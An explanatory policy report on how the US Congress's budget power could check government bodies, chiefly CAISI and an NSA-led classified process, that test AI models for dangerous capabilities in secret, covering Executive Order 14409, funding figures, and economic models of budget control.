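# Legislative budget power as a check on government bodies that evaluate AI in secret

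## Who tests AI models in secret, and who pays for it

Governments now test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping an amateur make a poison. Part of this testing is classified, so only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see how officials ran a test or what they found. That excludes the public and most legislators. But legislators vote on the testing unit's budget, and they can raise or cut it, attach conditions to it, or write instructions into the secret part of the government's budget, even if most of them will never read a test result. How strong a check this is depends first on who does the testing and which law funds it.

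The main case is the United States, where in June 2026 White House officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. CAISI stopped publishing but kept testing models for the government. The halt was to last while agencies carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed the week before. That order set up a second, classified testing process and gave the key decision in it to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret networks.

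The Journal got the names and motives from unnamed people, so those details are less certain than the halt itself, which is well documented. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing and that members of Congress had started asking why in August.

### What a test produces, and why some of it stays secret

DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026, gives some idea of what an evaluation contains. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which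 were right about half the time. The best model was right about 67% of the time. The researchers also found that models usually answered a question even when they recognised it as potentially dual-use.

An evaluation leaves behind questions and an answer key, scores, a record of what each model wrote, and some knowledge of where its safeguards fail. Scale announced the general findings but withholds the test data to keep the test useful, not for national security reasons. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they score well because they have already been exposed to the questions.

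The argument for classification is strongest in cybersecurity. If a model finds a way into widely used software during a test, anyone who gets the test record could use it to break in until the software's maker repairs the flaw. A full table of results would also give a foreign intelligence service a fair idea of which attacks American agencies could now carry out with a model's help, and which ones they can't yet stop. Semafor's *View*, a commentary on the policy, similarly argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which has offensive and defensive value that a government would keep private anyway. Companies have their own interest in discretion, since they are handing over unreleased products.

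Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a sharp attack on the policy, accepts that evaluators should not release anything that would help someone mount an AI-powered cyberattack. It objects that the White House has withheld far more than that, including the definition of a covered model and the criteria evaluators use, so outsiders can't tell a sound review from a favour to a friendly company. This seems right about most of the withheld material. There is some reason to hide the exact threshold, because a developer who knew it could tune a model to land just below it. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing who takes part.

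### Executive Order 14409

An executive order is an instruction from the President to executive agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can't appropriate money. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken the country's lead in technology, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing.

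Under section 3, three departments share the work: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the Director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They had 60 days to start the process and had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is part of NIST, but the order does not mention it by name.

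The departments' first task was to build a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The process covers only cyber capabilities, not chemistry or biology, where a model might help someone make a weapon. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War, but nobody from the Commerce Department.

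The second task was to design a voluntary framework for dealing with the companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and it can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when those partners get the model, which could be well before the public release that news reports usually give as the endpoint. The section also states that none of this may be read as creating a compulsory licence.

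Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3 of the executive order has no equivalent provision for Congress. It doesn't require an annual report, a briefing by a set date, or notice when the NSA Director designates a model. Older statutes, which an executive order can't repeal, still require intelligence agencies to keep certain committees informed.

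The order leaves Congress a role only in the standard clauses at the end, where the President made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". Agencies can do the work only if Congress has given them money that they may lawfully spend on it. The only cost the order assigns to a particular department is for printing the order, which the Department of War must pay.

### The August framework

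The framework was due on 1 August, sixty days after 2 June, and a White House official told the news site Axios that it was complete by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies.

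Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on White House meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed-source models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Models that anyone can download are exempt. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". Fortune (2026) added that even much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results, or even disclose that a review took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, chose to mention it.

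Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It filed a request in August and sued four agencies on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written on the group's behalf. Allen says the review process has no legal authority of any kind. That is a litigant's claim, but when Trump signed the order, he cited only his general powers under the Constitution and the laws and named no statute that provides for such reviews.

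By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages in its first response. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". His *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) printed the first page. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the text of the framework and its legal basis. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused all of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, which drew on a copy of the same letter, confirms the refusal and adds that it came despite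 a September agreement with the group.

According to the index, the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Officials withheld it on three grounds: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal government advice. Another 28 records are mostly emails to AI companies about which trusted partners the government has cleared for early access to a model. Officials cited a draft executive order from May as the legal basis, and withheld that too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

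A length of only seven pages lends some support to the suggestion in the Semafor commentary that the government has little to hide because it has not worked out much yet. The substance may also be in the classified benchmarking documents, which the index doesn't list.

Officials have since met on the subject but have given no sign that they plan to publish. On 12 November Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, discussed testing under the June order at a closed White House meeting, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a separate, voluntary safety accord in September. According to the White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration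 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors will work for the companies, and the statement mentions no role for Congress.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it and changed its purpose at the start of Trump's second term. Until June 2026, it was the main government body that both tested models before release and told the public how they performed. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden years.

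Its troubles started in April, when the White House asked the former Anthropic researcher running the centre to resign after only a few days in the job. The Journal reported that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Around the same time, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. This emerged only in October, through Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information that cites a senior Commerce official. If the report is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he and others told it to stop publishing, and the halt looks less like one agency overruling another.

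In May the centre announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. The halt to publication followed in June, the same month the White House issued a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order had directed a new group to do what the centre was already doing.

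The second director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has filled in since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. By then the centre had been renamed again. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the White House unveiled a "super intelligence" executive order on 29 September. Executive Order 14434 told the whole executive branch to use that term for AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is the same unit and is still called CAISI here.

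Reuters reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November, citing two former officials who said that people at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

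OpenAI has been among those asking for a bigger CAISI, even though the centre examines its products. The companies know the centre's technical staff. AI analysts told the Journal that if national security officials ran the process, they could disrupt a company's release plans by judging a model too risky.

### How the money reaches the testers

Under the US Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress has passed a law appropriating it. In practice, Congress sets up and funds agency programmes through two kinds of law. An authorization creates or permits a programme and may state how much money Congress thinks it should get, but doesn't provide that money. An appropriation provides money for a stated purpose and period. A testing unit with an authorization but no appropriation would have a legal mandate and no money to carry it out. Agencies also commonly run programmes that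 no authorization law mentions by name, because an appropriation for a broader purpose covers them.

Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriations bills before the financial year starts on 1 October. It is usually late, so it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, generally at last year's rate and without permission to start anything new. Suppose Congress gave CAISI $10 million one year and meant to double it the next, but hadn't passed the bill by 1 October. Under a continuing resolution, the centre would stay at the $10 million rate until the bill passed.

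The June order came eight months into a financial year, so money for the classified process almost certainly came from sums Congress had voted for wider purposes before the process existed. One hint of this is that Trump, in section 2 of the order, told his budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds it could steer towards AI tools for detecting software flaws.

CAISI and the NSA are funded through separate bills. CAISI's money is part of NIST's budget, which is in the bill for Commerce, Justice and Science, and anyone can look up the figure. The NSA belongs to the Department of War and is funded through the defence bill, in accounts whose public totals are too broad to show what the agency spends on anything in particular. The details are in a classified annex, a secret document that accompanies the bill or its report.

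Each appropriations bill starts in its own House and Senate subcommittees. Separate committees write the authorizations and oversee the programmes.

| Body | Part in the testing | Appropriations bill | Committees that authorize and oversee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models; its parent, NIST, has a consulting role under the order | Commerce, Justice, Science | House Science, Space, and Technology; Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
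| NSA | Helps to run the classified benchmarking; its Director designates covered models | Defense | House and Senate Armed Services; House and Senate Intelligence |
| CISA | Helps to run the classified benchmarking | Homeland Security | House Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Treasury | Helps to run the classified benchmarking | Financial Services and General Government | House Financial Services and Ways and Means; Senate Banking and Finance |
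| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on designations; answered the records request | Financial Services and General Government | House Oversight and Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

The two subcommittees that handle Commerce have the clearest view of a testing budget, but they have no control over the NSA's benchmarking. The defence subcommittees and the intelligence committees have power over the NSA but don't write CAISI's budget. A third bill funds the office where Cairncross works, who, according to the Journal, helped stop the publications.

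## Raising or cutting an evaluation body's budget

The most direct way Congress can use its budget power over a testing unit is to raise or cut the unit's funding. In principle, this works even if legislators know nothing about AI. Officials generally want to keep their staff and take on more work, so they have a reason to serve Congress well if it gives more money to units that do and less to units that don't. But legislators have to be able to tell which units are serving them well, and secrecy makes that much harder.

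### Three models of budget control

The best-known formal account is the economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with it. In his model, the bureau is the only supplier of its service. It knows how much the legislature values the service and what the service costs, but the legislature doesn't know the cost. The bureau offers a set amount of service for a set budget, which the legislature can only accept or refuse. The budget has to cover the cost, and the legislature will refuse any offer priced above what the service is worth to it.

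Suppose legislators value Q tests at aQ − bQ², so that each extra test is worth less than the one before, and suppose each test costs c. The legislature does best with (a − c)/(2b) tests, where the value of the last test equals its cost. A bureau that wants the biggest budget keeps adding tests until their total value just covers their total cost, which happens at (a − c)/b tests, twice as many.

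To put made-up numbers on this, let the first test be worth about $1 million, each later one $20,000 less, and let every test cost $600,000. The best number is 20 tests, which cost $12 million and are worth $16 million. The bureau offers 40 tests for $24 million. They are worth $24 million in total, so the legislature has no reason to refuse, but it gets nothing out of the deal. (If legislators would run out of uses for tests before that point, the bureau stops there and pads its costs instead.)

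Committees in Congress can amend a budget request, so a real agency rarely has this much power, and CAISI, at $10 million a year, doesn't look overfunded. But Congress does know less about an agency's work than the agency does. Niskanen's legislature can at least see how much service it received, while most members of Congress can't tell how many models the NSA has tested under the June order, let alone whether it tested them well.

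Jeffrey Banks's *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989) models a budget process in which only the agency knows its true costs, but the legislature can pay for an audit that reveals them. Because audits are expensive, a sensible legislature won't order one for every request. The prospect of an audit still restrains what the agency asks for, though less so as audits become more expensive. An audit of classified AI testing would be very expensive, since few people have the required security clearance, a need to know, and enough technical skill to judge whether a test was any good.

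*The "Power of the Purse" and its Implications for Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2001), by Michael Ting, examines the choice of policy rather than the price of a service. The agency and the legislature may disagree about what to do, and the legislature tries to influence the agency's choice through its funding. This is closer to the dispute over CAISI, which is about whether to publish, not what a test costs. Funding can change such an agency's choice only if the agency cares more about the money than about getting its way. Cutting the budget as a punishment would also take money from work that the legislature wants done.

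### An illustrative threat

A small example shows how much depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose a testing unit has cleared a model that turns out to be dangerous, and its managers would rather nobody knew. Hiding the result is worth G to them, in embarrassment avoided and goodwill kept. The legislature finds out with probability q, and if it does, it makes a budget cut that costs the unit L. Hiding the result therefore costs the managers q × L on average, and the threat restrains them only if

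q × L > G.

In this illustration, the unit gets $10 million a year, which is about the size of CAISI's budget. The punishment is a 20% cut, so L is $2 million, and hiding the result is worth $300,000 to the managers.

If the unit publishes most of its work, outside researchers can rerun a test, and a rival company can complain about a lenient one. Suppose this gives the legislature an even chance of discovering a hidden result, so q = 0.5. The expected loss from hiding it is then $1 million, which is more than the unit gains. If the work is classified, the legislature depends on a few cleared staff, an inspector general, a whistleblower, or an accident with the model. Suppose q is then 0.05. The expected loss falls to $100,000, which is less than the unit gains. With these values of G and L, the threat stops working once q drops below 15%.

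A bigger cut doesn't help much. To bring the expected loss back to $1 million at q = 0.05, the legislature would have to cut $20 million, which is twice the whole budget. Withholding the whole budget for a year would produce an expected loss of $500,000, enough to deter managers who value the secret at $300,000, but carrying out the threat would leave the government with no tests from the unit for that year.

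Even the 20% cut would leave the legislature with fewer testers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, a $2 million cut would remove nearly six people from a unit whose entire budget would pay for fewer than thirty. By the time legislators learn of the hidden result, the harm from hiding it has already happened. The cut can't undo that harm and can only warn these and other managers against hiding results in future.

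Officials can work this out too, and may doubt that Congress would make the cut. If p is the chance that it does, the condition becomes q × p × L > G. If p is one in four, the expected loss for the unit that publishes falls from $1 million to $250,000, which is too little to deter its managers. The classified unit's expected loss falls to $25,000.

A threat to refuse a raise is more believable than a threat to cut the budget, because refusing a raise removes no testers who are already at work and Congress can do it by not acting. But Congress fails to act for many other reasons, so a unit that gets no raise learns very little about what legislators think of it.

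The example also treats the agency as one person who both hides the result and suffers the cut. In June 2026 White House officials decided that CAISI should stop publishing, but CAISI's budget doesn't fund their offices. A 20% cut would have had almost no direct effect on them, while CAISI's scientists would have lost their jobs or projects because of an order from above. For the officials who made the decision, L was close to zero, and no value of q would have made up for that.

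### CAISI's money, and what others think it needs

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave NIST $1.847 billion, according to a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee. In the statement accompanying the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that on CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have complied while giving CAISI much less, as long as it spent the rest of the $55 million on other AI work. Congress also told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

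The centre had received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In fiscal 2025, one of those years, a stopgap measure funded everything under the Commerce bill for the full year, so the unchanged amount reflected Congress's failure to finish its bills more than any view of the centre.

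CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to help agencies replace old computer systems. IFP counts half of the loan in each year, which brings its estimate of CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. The loan's stated purpose covered only part of the centre's mission, including building evaluation tools and testing models and their safeguards.

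The White House asked Congress to nearly triple CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2027. According to IFP, it requested $27 million, made up of a base of $11 million and another $16 million for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress. The White House later told the centre to stop publishing, which suggests that a bigger budget does not necessarily make an agency more open.

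In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The authorization itself would supply no money. Obernolte called the $20 million figure insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both, explaining that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed.

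There may also have been a more practical reason. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two unnamed people who said that a House rule bars bills from authorizing more than a ceiling the Appropriations Committee sets, and that CAISI's ceiling was $20 million. They said the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't quite match Roll Call's report that Obernolte offered his and then withdrew it. If the ceiling was real, the appropriators had already settled the amount before the committee that knows most about CAISI voted.

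At a hearing in July, Obernolte said again that the centre would need closer to $100 million, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could benefit from more resources. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said at the June meeting that she would have supported the amendment. So the centre's small budget doesn't stem from open disagreement between the parties.

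According to Transformer, the bill's main reporting provision is a study of whether CAISI should move out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to stand alone within the department, and whether it should have more powers and money. The bill highlights in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describe the centre's work with companies as voluntary. The study would inform legislators about the centre's organisation, but wouldn't in itself show them how any model performed.

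IFP made the most detailed estimate of what CAISI would cost, at up to $84 million a year. It took the tasks assigned to CAISI in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement of the renamed centre, then estimated how many people each would need by talking to organisations that evaluate models and looking at staffing in comparable bodies. The four groups of tasks account for $52 million. The largest are developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million, and running evaluations and following the field, at $13.7 million. The other $32 million covers support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. IFP also estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million. It would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and drop many of the secondary tasks.

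The last column of the table divides each amount by IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee. This assumes the centre spends all its money on technical staff, which it couldn't do, so the real staff numbers would be lower.

| Amount | Dollars a year | Status | Technical staff at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to 10 million | Law and accompanying statement | 29 |
| Appropriation plus half the loan | About 15 million | Available in fiscal 2026 | 43 |
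| H.R. 9363 | 20 million | Approved in committee; supplies no money | 57 |
| IFP's limited centre | 26 million | Estimate | 74 |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | 27 million | Request | 77 |
| IFP's fully equipped centre | 84 million | Estimate | 240 |
| Obernolte's amendment | 100 million | Withdrawn | 286 |

IFP is an advocate, and its estimate depends on a list of tasks that the Action Plan recommends but doesn't require. Its method is also rough, as IFP admits in its notes, because it uses one salary for everybody, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Still, the lower figure, for the limited version, is very close to the White House's own request, which makes it easier to trust than the higher one.

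CAISI's supporters disagree by a factor of five about what it should cost. This resembles Niskanen's problem in that the legislature doesn't know the right amount, but here the agency may not know it either. If Congress cut the budget by 20%, the centre's managers could hardly tell whether it was punishing them or had preferred a lower estimate.

### The 2027 bills and the December deadline

The House Appropriations Committee reported its Commerce bill for fiscal 2027, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on 15 May 2026, before the halt to publication. The bill would give NIST's research account $1 billion, about a fifth less than in 2026, and reserve $274.6 million of that for local projects that members of Congress requested. That would leave $725 million for NIST's own research and measurement programmes, according to the committee's Democrats.

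The bill's paragraph on NIST doesn't mention CAISI. The amount for a programme of this size normally appears in the committee's report, as the 2026 amount did in the accompanying statement. In the bill itself, members vote on a total for all of NIST's laboratories, and NIST's managers would have a good deal of say in how to spread a smaller total. CAISI could therefore lose a fifth of its budget because Congress shrank the whole account, without anyone in Congress considering CAISI's conduct.

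NIST could also soften a cut, because the bill makes the research money "available until expended", which means the agency can keep what it hasn't spent by the end of the year. It can use any leftover money to keep a programme running after a cut, so a cut that Congress meant managers to feel in October might not affect them until much later.

The Senate committee published its version on 12 November, six weeks into the financial year the bill was supposed to cover. The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST and two other agencies. The $81.06 billion bill also pays for federal prisons, space missions and preparations for the 2030 census. CAISI's $10 million is about one part in 8,000 of the total. A subcommittee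 can change that figure if a member cares about it, but members have to cover the rest of the bill in the same few weeks.

Neither version was law when the financial year began. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap that funded the government until 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. A dispute mainly over money for the war in Iran held up a further extension. As of 3 December Congress still had no law to fund agencies past the deadline, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). A lapse in funding would have been the third of the year.

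Most people involved expected another stopgap. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, told reporters that he heard nobody talking about finishing the annual bills, only about an extension into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had sent Congress a list of "anomalies", exceptions that let particular programmes spend above last year's rate or start something new. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) highlights several, including missile defence, submarines, NASA's Moon programme, wildfires and disease surveillance. CAISI isn't among those highlighted, although the White House had asked earlier in the year for $16 million to expand the centre.

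Without an exception, the stopgap to 31 March that the White House suggested would give CAISI roughly $5 million for the first half of the financial year. If Congress then passed a full-year bill with the $27 million that the White House originally wanted, the centre would have to spend $22 million in six months, an annual rate of $44 million. It would struggle to hire that fast, even with people waiting to join.

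The delay also weakens the budget as a threat. Congress's first regular chance to respond to the June halt to publication by changing CAISI's budget would be a full-year bill at the end of March 2027, nine months after the decision. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so different people will be writing that bill. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), from the law firm Akin, notes that an extension to March would let the new majorities revisit spending levels for the year. That makes a change in CAISI's budget somewhat more likely, but an official deciding in June whether to withhold a result would have had little idea who would be judging that decision.

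### What a larger budget would buy

A larger budget would mostly pay for more staff, because running a test well takes a lot of labour. A model's score depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and work through a long task, so evaluators have to try several set-ups before they can be fairly sure they have seen the best it can do. IFP adds that they then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's intermediate reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A centre with few evaluators has to test fewer models or test them less carefully.

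Pay is part of CAISI's hiring problem. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies, and that he wanted an organisation that could bring talented people in for "tours of duty". A larger appropriation would help with pay, but the hiring cap in H.R. 9363 could still leave the centre with money for experts it is not allowed to hire.

Transformer reports that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by Britain's better-funded institute and none found by CAISI. This is consistent with CAISI having too few staff, but the companies write these documents and choose whom to credit, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses that they left out.

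More money could also pay for secure facilities. A centre needs approved rooms, separate computers and staff with clearances to work with classified intelligence on foreign models, or to test whether a model can break into a sensitive system. These would let CAISI take on work that now has to go to an intelligence agency, but they would also make it easier to restrict more of CAISI's own work to people with clearances. Legislators who fund a secure laboratory to get better tests may therefore be able to read fewer of the results.

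Third, a larger budget could give CAISI some independence from the companies. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so it relies on developers for free access and has a reason to stay on good terms with them. With its own computing budget, it could pay for ordinary commercial access and spend as long as it liked testing models that anyone can download. It would still need a company's consent to test an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards turned off, unless the law required developers to provide them.

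A larger budget would not make other officials listen to CAISI either. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted the model, and that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among advisers close to the President. No federal official or AI company has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

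An appropriation doesn't by itself make results visible. The White House halted CAISI's publications without changing its budget, and the centre went on testing. If Congress doubled the appropriation to the $20 million in H.R. 9363 and changed nothing else, the centre might carry out twice as many assessments, but Congress still couldn't read them. A larger staff would help indirectly, because more people could testify, talk to an inspector general or object when somebody buries a finding, which might raise q a little in the example above. Legislators who want to see the results would do better to attach that requirement to the money than to rely on a larger sum.

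### When testing or money moves elsewhere

Cutting CAISI's budget to protest secrecy would weaken the more open of the two bodies. The government would still want to know what new models can do. If CAISI could no longer find out, officials would probably turn to the classified process that the June order set up.

The money cut from CAISI wouldn't go directly to the NSA, because each appropriations bill has its own spending limit. If the Commerce subcommittees took $2 million from CAISI, it could go to another programme in the same bill, such as weather satellites. The NSA would pay for the extra testing with money from the defence bill, where outsiders wouldn't notice another $2 million.

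Cutting CAISI's budget to punish secrecy could increase secrecy if the tests move to a classified unit. Suppose CAISI does all the testing and Congress has a 50% chance of discovering a hidden bad result. If a 20% budget cut sends a fifth of the tests to a classified unit, where the chance is 5%, the average chance of discovery falls to 41%. This is only an argument from incentives so far, because the classified process came from an executive order, not a budget cut. But the order gave the government another place to send tests, so officials who prefer the classified route have less reason to fear a future threat to cut CAISI's budget.

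CAISI can also offset a cut with money from elsewhere. The Technology Modernization Fund loan was worth $5 million a year over its two years, two and a half times the $2 million cut in the example. If the Commerce subcommittees had made that cut, the centre would still have had more than $10 million to spend. The fund gets its appropriation through a different bill, the one for Financial Services and General Government. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reported that both committees' 2027 versions of that bill would give the fund $5 million. The White House had requested no new money for the fund and proposed instead to let agencies transfer up to $100 million a year in unspent money into it, with the budget office's approval. That would have made the fund much larger, using money that Congress had approved for other purposes.

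Congress regains some of its power when a loan comes due. The GSA required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment made from February 2024, and since May 2025 it has favoured full repayment. If CAISI's loan is on the earlier terms, the centre owes at least $5 million, or half its annual appropriation. Future Congresses would in effect pay for tests that an earlier Congress had not funded.

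IFP recommends several other funding sources for keeping CAISI going if Congress fails to provide enough money. They would work just as well if Congress had deliberately refused it. NIST's research account held about $1.1 billion by IFP's count, and its managers have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of that. Replacing CAISI's whole $10 million would take a little over 1% of the discretionary part. The law for 2026 restricts such transfers, and the "up to $10 million" ceiling is one obstacle, but the committees have to notice a transfer before they can object to it. The Commerce Department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which IFP says typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments. The department's leaders could use it to cover the cut in the example several times over with a single decision.

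Other agencies can help CAISI without giving it a budget of its own. Under the Economy Act, one agency can pay another for work, so the Department of Energy, for example, could buy an evaluation from CAISI. Agencies can also lend it staff while still paying their salaries. IFP doubts that these arrangements could support even its limited version of the centre. For the legislature, they also have the drawback that the centre's budget line no longer shows how much testing it does or for whom. An intelligence agency that bought an evaluation would probably also want to decide who sees the result.

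Help from companies is harder still for Congress to take away. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a non-profit foundation that could take money from industry and philanthropies for work at NIST, such as fellowships and joint projects with companies. Congress would still have to pay for CAISI's core work. But developers already give CAISI early access to their models, which Congress can't replace with funding. A company that dislikes how CAISI behaves can withhold its next model without waiting for an appropriations bill.

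## Attaching conditions to the money

Congress can set conditions on how an agency spends its budget without changing the budget's size. It can require the agency to write a report, withhold part of the money until the agency does something (budget staff call this a fence), or forbid spending on a named activity through a limitation rider. When the work is secret, reports and fences have an advantage over budget cuts. A threat to cut the budget works only if legislators discover what managers have hidden, but anyone on a committee can notice that a report hasn't arrived. Omissions within a report are much harder to notice.

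### Required reports, and which words are law

An order for a report should name the official who must write it, the committees that will get it, the deadline, the questions to answer, and whether the answers may be classified. The spending package that Congress passed in February 2026 came with several such orders about AI, according to an Akin summary on Mondaq. The Treasury had 270 days to tell the House and Senate Appropriations Committees how much it uses AI in sanctions, anti-money-laundering and intelligence-gathering programmes. The Pentagon had 90 days to report on a group of technologies that includes AI, with quarterly updates until September 2027. The Federal Communications Commission only had to brief Congress on AI-generated robocalls, and a briefing may leave no written record for other legislators.

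An order of this kind usually carries no penalty. If the report is late, committee staff make phone calls, the chair may write a letter, and next year's bill may repeat the demand. Officials can also meet the deadline by submitting a few general pages.

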